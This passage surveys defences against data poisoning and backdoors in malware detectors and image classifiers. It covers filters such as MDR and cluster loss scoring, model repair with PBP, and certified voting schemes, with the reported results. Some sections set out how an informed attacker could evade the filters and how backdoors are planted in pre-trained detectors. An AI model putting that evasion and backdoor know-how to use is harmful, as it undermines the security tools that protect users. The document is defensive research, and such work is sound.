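Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, designed MDR, a filter that uses SHAP values to find the trigger in a malware dataset. They reasoned that poisoned files must share an unusual number of feature values that push the model strongly towards "benign". Ordinary programs may share a few such values, but rarely so many.

MDR works as follows:

1. Drop features that hardly vary between files.
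2. Train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real detector, and compute SHAP values for each file. Keep only the feature-value pairs that push the verdict strongly towards benign.
3. Count how many of these pairs each two files have in common. This is their similarity.
4. Build a graph in which each file is a point and similarity sets the strength of the link between two points. Divide it into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which moves points between groups as long as this makes the links inside groups stronger than chance would predict.
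5. For each community, take the pairs that hold it together and copy them into the feature vectors of known malware. The community whose pairs lower the malware scores the most is the suspicious one.
6. Work out which combination of pairs is the trigger, and remove every file in the dataset that contains it.

In the last step, MDR scores each combination by dividing its number of occurrences inside the suspicious community by its number outside. In a community of 1,000 files, a combination that is common in goodware might appear in 950 of them and in 40,000 files elsewhere, for a score of about 0.02. The trigger might appear in 900 of them and in only three files elsewhere, for a score of 300. MDR then removes files that contain the trigger, whether or not they are in the community, so this step can spare ordinary programs that were grouped there by accident and catch poisoned files that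 the clustering put elsewhere.

*Make Data Reliable* reports that MDR removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned files across datasets and attack conditions. The reported false positive rate, meaning the share of clean files that the filter wrongly removed, was below 0.1%. MDR did far better than the clustering filter in the 2020 attack study, which removed about a third of all goodware to catch 64% of the poison. The code released with *Make Data Reliable* covers EMBER and Contagio, a collection of PDF files, and includes a run on EMBER with no attack. The team also changed both the surrogate and the final detector, and concluded that the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

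MDR's near-perfect results come from attacks that closely fit its assumptions. Wang and colleagues poisoned the datasets with two strategies from the 2020 study, both of which give every poisoned file the same values in the same features. MDR counts exact matches, so if an attacker varied the values from file to file, the poisoned files would share fewer feature-value pairs, and no single combination would identify them all. Varying the values would also weaken the backdoor, but these results don't show whether the filter or the backdoor would fail first.

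### Scoring clusters one batch at a time

The filter by Severi and colleagues starts with a small set of files that are probably clean and gradually adds to it, retraining as it goes, until only the most suspicious goodware is left out. The filter doesn't need exact matches or an explanation tool.

The defender first picks the features to use for clustering, because in thousands of dimensions almost every file is far from every other and dense groups are hard to find. A decision tree trained on the data ranks the features by how much splitting on each one reduces entropy, the mixture of malware and goodware in the resulting groups. The filter keeps the top 16 features for EMBER and four of about 1,100 for network traffic. It might miss the trigger if it kept too few features, and too many would break up the clusters.

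OPTICS, a density-clustering algorithm similar to HDBSCAN, then clusters the goodware on these features. Poisoned files have the same or similar values in the important features, so they should fall into a few clusters.

The filter assumes that the largest cluster is clean. It trains a model on this cluster plus all the malware and computes the average loss on each of the other clusters. Loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. With the usual logarithmic loss, a goodware file has a loss of 0.11 if the model assigns it a 90% probability of being benign, and 1.20 if the model assigns it 30%. The filter adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set and repeats the process with a new model.

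A poisoned cluster should keep a high loss because the model has not yet learned that the trigger means "benign". Unusual but harmless software may also have a high loss at first. The table shows a made-up case with five clusters, in which the filter adds one cluster per round.

| Cluster | Files | Loss under first model | Loss under second model | Loss under third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the largest | 5,000 | in training set | in training set | in training set |
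| B | 1,200 | 0.10 | in training set | in training set |
| C | 900 | 0.45 | 0.25 | in training set |
| D, unusual goodware | 300 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| E, poisoned | 200 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

If the defender had ranked the clusters only once, D would have looked worse than the poison. D's loss falls once the training set contains B and C, which have something in common with it, so the filter adds D in the third round. The training set then contains four of the five clusters, and the filter stops.

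Severi and colleagues stop at 80% of clusters in the simpler version of the method. This is a share of clusters, not files, so the number of files left over depends on the size of the remaining clusters. Another version, called loss analysis, replaces the fixed share with a cut-off that depends on the losses. Severi's 2024 dissertation, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, includes the same work and sets this cut-off at two standard deviations.

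The defender can then either filter or patch the clusters that are still outside the clean set. Filtering discards them. Patching keeps the files but overwrites their most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set, in the hope of destroying the trigger while keeping the rest of the information. After either step, the defender trains the final detector.

The process takes about 16 rounds of training and one final run when it uses steps of 5% and stops at 80%. This is much more computation than training once but far less than RONI needs, and most rounds use only part of the data. Severi and colleagues consider the amount of computation reasonable for decision trees and small neural networks. The method needs no clean reference set, but it relies on the largest cluster being clean.

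#### Results on EMBER

For the malware test, Severi and colleagues used 60,000 EMBER files and LightGBM, and averaged the results over two random seeds. They tested two kinds of trigger. In an independent trigger, the attacker chooses each feature's value separately, so the combination may not occur in any real program. In a combined trigger, the values occur together in real goodware. Northeastern University's *Poisoning static malware classification*, a set of lecture slides on the original attack, describes independent triggers as stronger but easier to identify than combined ones.

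Filtering with loss analysis worked against both the independent and Combined triggers. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 24.5% and 98.7% for the independent triggers and between 3.9% and 49.0% for the Combined trigger. Filtering reduced these rates to about 6% to 7% and under 2%, respectively. The result for the Combined trigger is encouraging because it is the one designed to blend in, though at the low end of its range the attack rarely succeeded even without filtering.

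The filtered detectors had a false positive rate of 2.0% to 2.4%. Severi and colleagues don't give the rate for an undefended detector on the same EMBER sample, so the effect of filtering on the rate is uncertain. The nearest comparison is with the patched detectors, which trained on all the files and had rates of 1.64% to 1.84%. On 100,000 harmless files, filtering would cause roughly 160 to 760 more false alarms than patching, an increase that would matter to a vendor. The unpoisoned LightGBM detector in the 2020 study had a rate of only 1.12%, but it trained on ten times as many files, which probably explains much of the difference.

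Patching had a lower false positive rate, but it mostly failed on EMBER and often left the attack success rate higher than with no defence. This may be because the trigger includes features that the filter doesn't overwrite. Random values would then hide only part of the trigger, and the model could learn the rest, which would still appear in hundreds of files labelled benign.

#### Results on network traffic

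Patching did much better on the botnet data. With a gradient-boosted model and the fixed 80% rule, Severi and colleagues reduced attack success from 51–88% to at most 6.5% with filtering and at most 11% with patching. False positive rates were 0.02–0.21% after filtering and at most 0.08% after patching. The amount of poison made little difference, even at 5% of the training set.

A neural network did worse under the same filter. After filtering, its F1 score was 46% to 65%, compared with 86% to 97% for the gradient-boosted model, and its false positive rate was as high as 1.6%. Between 11% and 32% of the poisoned samples stayed in its training set. The procedure can run with any model, but its results depend on which one is used.

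The filter also missed many samples with a stealthier trigger, which a statistical model had generated to look like normal traffic. With the gradient-boosted model, 31% to 65% of the poisoned samples got through. Severi and colleagues argue that this does limited harm because such a trigger is weaker. With the neural network, the generated trigger caused misclassifications even without poisoning, as Ho and colleagues had seen with malware. No filter on the training set can be expected to prevent those misclassifications.

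#### An attacker who knows the filter

Severi and colleagues discuss four ways an informed attacker might try to evade their defence, but they argue from the attacker's constraints and don't report tests.

The attack that worries the researchers most uses a trigger in less important features. The filter clusters files only by the top features, so it might miss such a trigger. The researchers expect that using less important features would weaken the attack, and they note that it's hard to find enough features that the attacker can change and the filter ignores. This argument is less reassuring on EMBER. In the 2020 study the attacker could change only 17 features independently, and nothing guarantees that these overlap with the 16 features chosen by the defender's decision tree. The good results suggest enough overlap for the triggers tested, but another trigger might have less.

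An attacker could also try to place some of the poison in the largest cluster, which the filter accepts without testing. They would have to estimate where the defender's data is densest and still keep the trigger effective. Severi and colleagues think this would be difficult, but say that the outcome is uncertain. If it worked, it would be especially damaging, because every later model would train on that poison and give the other poisoned clusters a lower loss.

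An attacker could use several triggers to spread the poison over many clusters, but each trigger would then appear in fewer files, and the model would learn it less well. The last option is to add so many odd files that other clusters look worse than the poisoned ones, which would push the poison into the accepted 80%. This is easier to carry out, but the attacker would have to change a large part of the training set, which makes the attack easier to notice.

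Making a trigger harder to detect may not always make it much less effective. When Utomo and colleagues changed only the values of a trigger's features, an isolation forest's recall of poisoned samples on EMBER ranged from 0% to 100%, and some of the hard-to-find triggers still worked most of the time. They didn't test iterative cluster scoring, so its results on those triggers are unknown.

### Testing an audit by retraining

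Researchers often rank filters by how well they find poison, assuming that the best detector also gives the safest model. In October 2026, Dey and Islam tested this assumption in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* by retraining a model on the data each filter kept. They used CIFAR-10 photographs, not malware. The attack, FLIP, switched 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels and left the images unchanged. A network trained on the poisoned data misclassified almost all images containing the attack's trigger.

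Researchers compared several label audits, which look for samples whose labels don't fit. One counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label. Another compares the image with the average of each class, called a prototype, and flags the image if it fits another class better. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class.

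The usual score for ranking audits is AUROC, the chance that an audit gives a random poisoned sample a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for an attack that makes the model mistake dogs for cats. Each audit deleted 2,728 images. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time.

| Audit | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
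|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 23.0% |
| Prototype, outliers trimmed | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The two audits with the lowest AUROC produced by far the safest models. AUROC covers the whole ranking, including tens of thousands of clean images that no defender would delete, while the retrained model depends only on the few thousand at the top. A score that concentrates on the top of the ranking was more informative, but it still ranked the trimmed prototype audit above the plain one, even though the trimmed audit left slightly more of the attack.

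Dey and Islam also found that the choice of features mattered more than the choice of audit. The neighbour disagreement audit scored 0.546, close to guessing, when it used the poisoned model's learned representation. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels. The first score was low because the poisoned model had learned to fit the wrong labels, so the mislabelled images no longer stood out in its representation.

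The poisoned model's loss was a poor way to identify poison for much the same reason. A filter that used this loss had to delete 29,393 clean images, more than half the dataset, to catch 90% of the poison in the dog and cat experiment, while the trimmed prototype audit deleted 2,082. Severi and colleagues also rank by loss, but they score each cluster with a model that has not been trained on it, which should avoid most of the problem as long as the clusters already accepted are clean.

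The prototype audit was the best audit but also the easiest to evade. When the attacker knew about it and chose labels to get past it, it found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the neighbour disagreement audit found 58.5%. Finding more changed labels didn't always clearly reduce attack success, however. In one comparison over repeated runs, one audit caught 45.0% of the changed labels and another caught 28.4%, but attack success in the retrained models differed by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

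These numbers don't transfer directly to malware. In a clean-label backdoor the labels are correct, so a label audit has no error to find. DINOv2 also represents the kind of photographs in CIFAR-10 well, and a malware vendor would need a model that represents programs similarly well and was trained on data the attacker couldn't poison.

Malware filters can also be tested by retraining the model on the filtered data, and Severi and colleagues' failure to patch a model on EMBER shows why this test is needed. A vendor that doesn't know the real trigger could plant a harmless practice backdoor in a copy of its training set, run the filter, retrain, and check whether the backdoor still works. This would only test the filter against the kinds of trigger the vendor had thought to try.

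## The case for robust training and for repairing the trained model

A defender doesn't have to find the poisoned files if the model never learns the backdoor or if the backdoor can be removed later. Robust training changes how a model learns from untrusted data. Repair starts with a trained model and usually a small amount of clean data.

Most robust training methods come from image research. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) gives two representative examples: anti-backdoor learning, and training with clipped and noisy gradients. No published work appears to test either one on a malware backdoor.

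### Anti-backdoor learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues found that neural networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. They tried nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each time poisoning 10% of the training images. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images during the first few epochs, or passes through the training set, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. Networks learn the poisoned images faster because a trigger is a simple and reliable clue to the label, while most photographs contain only weaker clues.

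Deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't solve the problem. Some poisoned images still have a high loss, and certain attacks work with only 50 or 100 of them. If training goes on for long enough, many clean images also reach a low loss. The method therefore keeps the two groups apart for longer, then uses the images it catches to undo the backdoor:

1. Train for 20 epochs with a floor on the loss. If a sample's loss drops below 0.5, which means the network gives the correct label a probability above about 61%, reverse the training for that sample to push its loss back up. Clean samples tend to stay near the floor, but the network learns poisoned ones so fast that they fall through it.
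2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train for another 80 epochs. Lower the loss on the remaining samples as usual, but raise it on the ones set aside.

The set-aside group doesn't have to contain every poisoned sample, because raising the loss on a few weakens the link between the trigger and the label for all of them. When half of the training images were poisoned, setting aside 1% still reduced attack success from 100% to between 5% and 27% for the four attacks tested.

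Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy compared with the undefended models. Attack success fell below 0.1% for two clean-label attacks. On unpoisoned data, the method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was less effective when the attacker blended the trigger into the whole image, leaving attack success at 16% to 25%. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers look too much like patterns in clean images. Combined triggers, which imitate real goodware, may cause the same problem.

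The method may also fail on malware for a more basic reason. In a clean-label attack the poisoned files are real goodware, and a network may learn many ordinary programs as quickly as it learns the poisoned ones. EMBER is an easy dataset, so a large share of its clean files would probably reach the loss floor within a few epochs. The 1% of files with the lowest loss would be 6,000 out of 600,000. If most of them were ordinary goodware, the last step would train the detector to call them malicious.

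The cluster filter by Severi and colleagues instead treats a high loss as suspicious, because it scores files the model hasn't trained on yet.

### Limiting the influence of each sample

A network learns through small changes to its weights. The gradient for a training sample gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss on that sample. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned samples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, and gradients that point in a different direction. They proposed reducing both differences during training, without trying to identify the poisoned samples.

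They tested this with DP-SGD, a training algorithm designed to protect the privacy of people in a dataset. DP-SGD clips every gradient that exceeds a set length, shortening it to that length, and then adds random noise. If the limit is 1, a poisoned sample with a gradient of length 7 has no more effect than a clean one with a gradient of length 1.

Clipping worked fairly well against an attacker who used one poisoned sample to make the model misclassify one chosen target. On a dataset of purchase records, it reduced attack success from 46.6% to 9.3% and lowered the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success from 50% to 21%, but accuracy fell by almost half. A suitable amount of noise gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10 and reduced the loss of accuracy to 15%.

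The defense was much less useful against an attacker with several poisoned samples. In tests on the purchase records, clipping alone left attack success above 94%, although the attacker needed about five poisoned samples on average instead of one. Heavy noise reduced attack success to 7% for a simple linear model and 0% for a small neural network, but these models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy.

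Clipping limits each sample separately, but many small changes in the same direction still add up. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 512 training files contains about five poisoned ones on average, all with the same trigger. Adding enough noise to hide their combined effect might also hide small malware families that the detector needs to learn. The AndroZoo sample used for Jigsaw Puzzle has 400 families with an average of only 37 files each.

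*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes early results of DP-SGD against backdoors as not promising. It also cites an argument that any robustness may come from other training settings rather than the noise.

### Noise-tolerant training for Android malware

Android researchers have worked on the related problem of training on data with accidental labelling errors. Xu, Li and Deng (2021), in *Differential Training*, downloaded VirusTotal's reports on 50,000 apps in 2016 and again in 2018, and found that the labels of 5,310 had changed. Their method looks for wrong labels and flips them before the real detector is trained.

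It trains two identical neural networks, one on the whole training set and the other on a small random part of it, such as 3,000 apps out of 50,000. For each app in the small part, it records the loss after every epoch in both networks and combines the losses into one list. Apps with correct labels tend to produce similar lists, and mislabelled apps tend to stand out. Thirteen outlier detectors vote on each app. If most of them flag it as an outlier, the method flips its label with a probability of 50%, which limits the damage from mistakes. It then draws another small part and repeats the process until the estimated share of wrong labels stabilizes.

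Xu and colleagues tested this on the training sets of three Android detectors, after randomly flipping about 10% of the labels. The F1 scores in the table come from test apps with reliable labels.

| Detector | Wrong labels left | F1 before correction | F1 after correction | F1 with all labels correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 1.3% | 89.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 55 hours |
| Drebin | 1.7% | 73.2% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 63 hours |
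| DeepRefiner | 3.5% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.6% | 102 hours |

These times are for a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Co-Teaching, an older method in which two networks pick training samples for each other, took 4 hours on the SDAC data and reached an F1 score of 96.0%, so it gives most of the benefit with far less computation. Differential Training also flipped some correct labels, including more than 2,000 in the DeepRefiner data. But because it only changes the labels, it works with any kind of detector, including those that use support vector machines, such as Drebin and SDAC.

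The experiments tested random labelling errors but not backdoors. A clean-label backdoor has no wrong labels to correct. The method's estimate of how many outliers to look for would also be wrong, because it is based on the network's error rate on held-out training data, which a backdoor hardly changes. The method might do better against mislabelled malware of the kind Košťál and Jureček used, but those poisoned files resemble one another much more than files with randomly flipped labels do, so they may not look like outliers.

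Later work has also focused on accidental labelling errors. *MalWhiteout* (2022) applies Confident Learning to Android labels, and *CalmDroid Core Set Based Active Learning for Multi Label Android Malware Detection* (2025) simulates real-world mislabelling.

### Reasons to repair a finished model

Robust training is only possible for whoever trains the model. *PBP* (2025), from a team at Vanderbilt University, gives several reasons why a defender may have to start from a trained model instead. A bank or hospital may buy its detector from a vendor or download it from a public repository. The training data may no longer be available because of privacy or retention rules. And when analysts notice that a detector keeps labeling certain malware as safe, adjusting it with a small dataset is quicker and cheaper than full retraining.

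A bought model may also have a backdoor that did not come from its training data. Di Cesare (2022) put backdoors directly into MalConv, a pre-trained malware detector, and two of the three methods succeeded 97% of the time. No filter on the training set could have detected these backdoors. D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues continued this work in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor!* (2023). According to *PBP*, detection methods from image research sometimes did no better than guessing on these malware models.

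The best-known early repair method is fine-pruning. It relies on the observation that triggered and clean inputs activate different neurons. The defender removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes the network, training it a little more on clean data to recover lost accuracy. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that the method completely disabled targeted backdoors in most cases.

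Later tests were much less favourable. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) planted one of the original backdoors again with different training settings, such as another learning rate, and fine-pruning failed. Clean inputs also activated the backdoor's neurons, so pruning didn't single them out. In a 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues, fine-pruning left average attack success at 75% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on traffic signs. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of search models, a backdoor also survived pruning followed by fine-tuning.

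### How PBP works

PBP also looks for the neurons responsible for the backdoor, but it reverses their training instead of removing them. The team first studied these neurons in a model whose trigger they knew, removing one neuron at a time and measuring how far the loss on triggered malware fell. If the loss fell from 4.0 to 1.5, for example, that neuron contributed a lot to the backdoor. In a clean model, the neurons selected this way responded about equally to malware with and without the trigger. In the backdoored model, the trigger shifted their responses, and the shift grew from layer to layer.

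A real defender doesn't have the trigger and can't run this test. PBP instead uses batch normalization, a common step that rescales the values inside a network. During training, each batch normalization layer records the average and variance of the values it receives. The poisoned files affect these records, which remain in the finished model.

**Finding the neurons.** The defender creates a new network with random weights, called the noise model, and trains it on clean files with two goals. It should classify the files correctly, and its layers should reproduce the averages and variances recorded in the suspect model. The loss is

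L = L_class + α · L_align,

where L_class measures classification errors and L_align adds up the differences in averages and variances over all layers. The weight α is small, and 0.005 worked best. To meet the second goal, the noise model has to rebuild some of the backdoor's effect on the network. PBP marks the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients during this training, and the resulting list is the neuron mask. The defender then discards the noise model.

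This step assumes that a neuron in the noise model plays the same role as the neuron in the same position in the suspect model. Two separately trained networks normally have no such correspondence. Matching the averages and variances neuron by neuron should create some correspondence, but how much is unclear.

**Fine-tuning with reversed gradients.** The defender adds random noise to the suspect model's weights, because otherwise fine-tuning tends to lead back to the backdoored state. The model then trains on the clean files, alternating between ordinary updates and masked ones. A masked update is

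new weight = old weight − η · m · gradient,

where η is the learning rate and m is −1 for masked neurons and 1 for all others. Suppose a weight is 0.80 and η times the gradient is 0.05. An ordinary update changes the weight to 0.75, and a masked one changes it to 0.85. Reversing the masked neurons at every step would damage normal detection too much, which is why the updates alternate.

### Results on EMBER and AndroZoo

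The team tested PBP on a neural network with three hidden layers. On EMBER they used the explanation-guided backdoor with a combined trigger. On AndroZoo they used Jigsaw Puzzle to protect Kuguo, the largest malware family in the sample. In the main experiments the defender had clean data equal to 10% of the training set, or about 60,000 files for EMBER.

They compared PBP with five other kinds of fine-tuning:

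- ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network
- fine-tuning only the last layer
- resetting the last layer, then fine-tuning everything
- resetting and freezing the last layer, then fine-tuning the rest
- feature shift tuning, which pushes the last layer's weights away from their original values

Fine-pruning was not among them, so these experiments don't show whether PBP is better. The table's last column gives the lowest attack success that any of the five achieved.

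| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success before → after PBP | Clean accuracy before → after PBP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% → 17.8% | 99.0% → 96.6% | 99.3% |
| EMBER | 1% | 98.8% → 15.4% | 98.9% → 96.5% | 99.2% |
| EMBER | 2% | 99.4% → 17.8% | 99.0% → 96.6% | 99.5% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.4% → 17.6% | 99.0% → 96.4% | 99.8% |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.9% → 3.8% | 98.5% → 96.8% | 70.4% |
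| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.9% → 13.3% | 98.6% → 96.9% | 97.1% |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 99.5% → 4.7% | 98.6% → 96.6% | 0.01% |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.7% → 0.9% | 98.6% → 96.9% | 1.9% |

PBP was the only method that worked on EMBER, and the only one that worked on AndroZoo at low poisoning rates. At higher rates on AndroZoo, feature shift tuning was at least as good. It almost eliminated the backdoor at a 2% poisoning rate, and it kept accuracy above 98.5% at 2% and 5%.

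The EMBER results need careful interpretation because the team counted all triggered malware, including files that a clean detector would miss. The trigger's values make almost any file look harmless, so even an unpoisoned detector let through about 70% of the triggered malware. Removing the backdoor completely would therefore have left that share near 70%. PBP reduced the share well below that level, so it must also have made the detector more likely to call files malicious.

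The fall in accuracy supports the same conclusion, because the team attributes it to harmless files that the repaired model flags as malware. Half of the EMBER test files are harmless, so if all the extra errors were false alarms, the false positive rate would rise by about 5 percentage points. That is about 5,000 more false alarms per 100,000 harmless files, far too many for a commercial product. The same calculation for AndroZoo gives about 2 points. A defender could get some of the same protection by lowering the detector's threshold, and a comparison at equal false positive rates would show how much PBP adds.

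On AndroZoo, 20 more ordinary epochs on the same clean data recovered some of the accuracy, raising it to between 97.5% and 98.2%. Attack success fell at three of the four poisoning rates but rose from 3.8% to 5.7% at the lowest.

#### Using less clean data

*PBP* also reports that clean data equal to 1% of the training set is enough to cut attack success from 100% to almost 0%. This result is for AndroZoo only, where 1% meant 983 apps. Attack success fell to between 0.7% and 4.0%, but accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. About 90% of the apps in this dataset are benign, so a detector that labeled every app benign would be about 90% accurate. Such a large drop in accuracy makes the smallest repair set hard to recommend.

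More clean data improved accuracy but didn't steadily reduce attack success, which was between 8% and 15% with a 5% repair set. The mix of files also mattered. Attack success stayed at 100% with malware from only three families but fell to 0.6% with about 30 families. With only one malicious app for every 100 harmless ones, attack success stayed at 49%.

The repair data can come from the original training set, as long as the defender knows that the chosen files are clean. The team didn't test what happens if some of them are poisoned. A defender who could easily check the whole training set wouldn't need to repair the model.

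#### Why Jigsaw Puzzle was easier to remove

Jigsaw Puzzle is harder than the other backdoor to detect with several methods, but it was easier to repair. This is probably because a clean model misses only 0.01% of malware carrying the Jigsaw Puzzle trigger, so nearly all of the attack's success comes from what the model learned from the poisoned samples, and training can undo that. On EMBER, much of the trigger's effect comes from ordinary differences between malware and goodware, which a detector needs to keep using.

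### Tree ensembles and the next retraining

PBP needs neurons, gradients and batch normalization layers. Gradient-boosted trees and Drebin's linear model have no neurons to mask, so PBP can't repair detectors such as the baseline released with EMBER. The cluster filter by Severi and colleagues doesn't have this limit. Anti-backdoor learning might be easier to adapt, since boosting also produces a loss for every file after each new tree, but this seems untested.

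A vendor could switch to a neural network. In the 2020 attack study, Severi and colleagues found that their network, which uses batch normalization, was slightly more accurate on EMBER than the LightGBM model. But accuracy on one dataset is only part of the decision, and the vendor would be replacing a working product in order to use a repair method that raises false alarms.

Repair also leaves the poisoned files in the training set. This doesn't matter much to a customer who bought the model and never had the files. A vendor that retrains from scratch on the same collection will get the backdoor back, and has to repair every new version until someone finds and removes the poisoned files. Each repair is fairly quick, since the team's EMBER experiment takes about 20 minutes, including training the backdoored model. But the clean data used for repair has to keep up with new malware families,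 and the vendor has to either repair only when it suspects a backdoor or repair every release and accept the loss of accuracy each time.

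## The case for voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

The filters and repair methods described so far are supported by test results, but none is guaranteed to stop an untried attack. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) poisoned only 0.1% of the EMBER training set, using a trigger of three features. MDR, the explanation-based filter, removed more than 99% of the poison in its developers' tests, but here about 64% of triggered malware still got past the detector after filtering, compared with 67% without a defence.

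Supporters of certified defences conclude that only a proof can protect against new attacks. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every attack that alters at most a stated number of training files, whatever those files look like. To get one, the defender usually trains many models on separate parts of the data, lets them vote, and works out how many votes the attacker could have changed.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

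Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the basic method, usually shortened to DPA:

1. Compute a number from each training file with a hash function, and use the remainder after dividing by k to put the file in one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show every new file to all k models and return the verdict with the most votes. A tie goes to the class with the lower number, which is "benign" if benign is 0 and malicious is 1.

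The hash that assigns each file to a part has to depend only on that file, so that adding one file can't move another. Levine and Feizi worked with images and used the sum of the pixel values, but a vendor could use a cryptographic hash of the file. Training also has to be repeatable, because the proof fails if the same part can produce two different models. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed.

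An inserted file changes one part, and so at most one model. In the worst case that model switches sides, which takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the loser, so the margin shrinks by two. If M models vote "malicious" and B vote "benign", a malicious verdict can withstand

r = ⌊(M − B − 1) / 2⌋

inserted files, where the brackets mean rounding down and the 1 allows for ties. For a benign verdict the 1 drops out. With ten models and a vote of 8 to 2 for "malicious", r is 2. Two poisoned files could turn the vote into 6 to 4, and a third could produce a tie, which would let the malware through.

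Deleting a file also counts as one change, and altering a file counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. An attacker who uploads new programs makes only insertions.

The proof also applies when the training set already contains poison. A vendor can compute r from the votes it sees, and if no more than r training files are poisoned, the verdict is the same as it would have been without them. The vendor doesn't need a clean reference set or any knowledge of the trigger. But r varies from one test file to another, and a close vote gives little or no protection. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files whose verdict is both correct and certified against at least a given number of poisoned files.

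### How many parts a detector needs

With k parts, even a unanimous vote can't certify a malicious verdict against k/2 or more inserted files, so a vendor needs more than twice as many parts as poisoned files.

| Training set | Poisoned files | Share | Parts needed | Files per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 12,001 | 50 |
| 600,000 | 600 | 0.1% | 1,201 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 201 | just under 500 |
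| 60 million | 6,000 | 0.01% | 12,001 | 5,000 |

The first row matches the main experiments in the 2020 attack study by Severi and colleagues. A model trained on about 25 malicious and 25 harmless programs can't learn much about either, and real votes are seldom unanimous. If 90% of the models agree, the margin is only 80% of the votes, and the vendor needs about 15,000 parts with 40 files each.

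Collecting more data helps against a fixed number of poisoned files but not against a fixed poisoning rate. If each part holds m files, the certified share of the training set is at most 1/(2m), so certifying against 1% poisoning always requires parts of 50 files or fewer. If the number of poisoned files is fixed, a training set of 60 million files, a realistic size for a security company, would give each of the 12,001 models about 5,000 to learn from. But the limit applies to all the poisoned files in the current training set, so an attacker who adds a few before every retraining will eventually exceed it.

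A training set with 100 poisoned files in 100,000 is close to the Jigsaw Puzzle attack. Splitting it into 201 parts puts about 500 apps in each. Only about one app in ten in that Android sample is malicious, so each part would have some 50 malicious apps. An average malware family has 37 files and can appear in at most 37 parts, so more than 160 models would have to recognise it without having seen an example.

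In tests on images, voting worked much better on an easy task than on a harder one. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each. The average model was 77% accurate, but the vote was right 96% of the time, and half of the test images kept a certified correct label against 448 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10 photographs, splitting the data into 50 parts of 1,000 images gave 70% accuracy, and half of the test images were certified against nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of changes to five. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half of the images, so it could not certify correct labels for half of them.

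### Finite Aggregation and bagging

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, got somewhat larger certificates by training several models on each sample. They split the training set into k × d small parts, copied each part into d of k × d larger subsets, and trained one model on each subset. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 models, and each sample is in the training data of 32 of them. Each model still trains on about a fiftieth of the data, so its accuracy hardly changes.

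Finite Aggregation improves on DPA because it uses a less pessimistic count of the votes that poison can flip. DPA assumes that every poisoned sample flips a vote from the winner to the loser. Finite Aggregation uses the actual votes of the 32 models that share a small part. If 12 of them already voted for the losing side, poison in that part can flip only the other 20. The certificate assumes that the attacker chose the parts where poison does the most damage.

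On CIFAR-10, this method raised certified accuracy against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%. Its largest gain on any dataset was 4.8 percentage points, on traffic signs. It required training 32 times as many models. When a vote is unanimous, one poisoned sample can flip all 32 models trained on it, so the limit stays at k/2 and a vendor still needs parts as small as before.

Bagging trains each model on a small random sample, or bag, of the whole training set instead of a fixed part. The defender uses many such models to estimate how often a random bag would produce each verdict. If few bags are likely to contain poison, the poison can't change a verdict that has a clear majority. Because the frequencies are estimates, the certificate has an error rate, typically 0.1% over a test set of known size. As Wang and colleagues point out, the errors add up in a product that keeps scanning new files.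 The vendor would have to train new models periodically to keep the guarantee. Certificates from DPA and Finite Aggregation have no such error rate, so the vendor can use the same models indefinitely.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) tested bagging on EMBER in *BagFlip*. They reduced every feature to a yes/no value and trained 1,000 neural networks on 300 files each. The vote was right on 82.7% of test files, which is surprisingly good for such small bags but far below the 98% or so that a normal detector reaches on this dataset. Certified accuracy was 72.9% if the attacker could rewrite 600 of the 600,000 training files in any way, 61.8% for 900 files, and zero for 1,200. With 1,200 poisoned files, about 45% of the bags would contain at least one, so the vote could be guaranteed only if almost all the other models were right.

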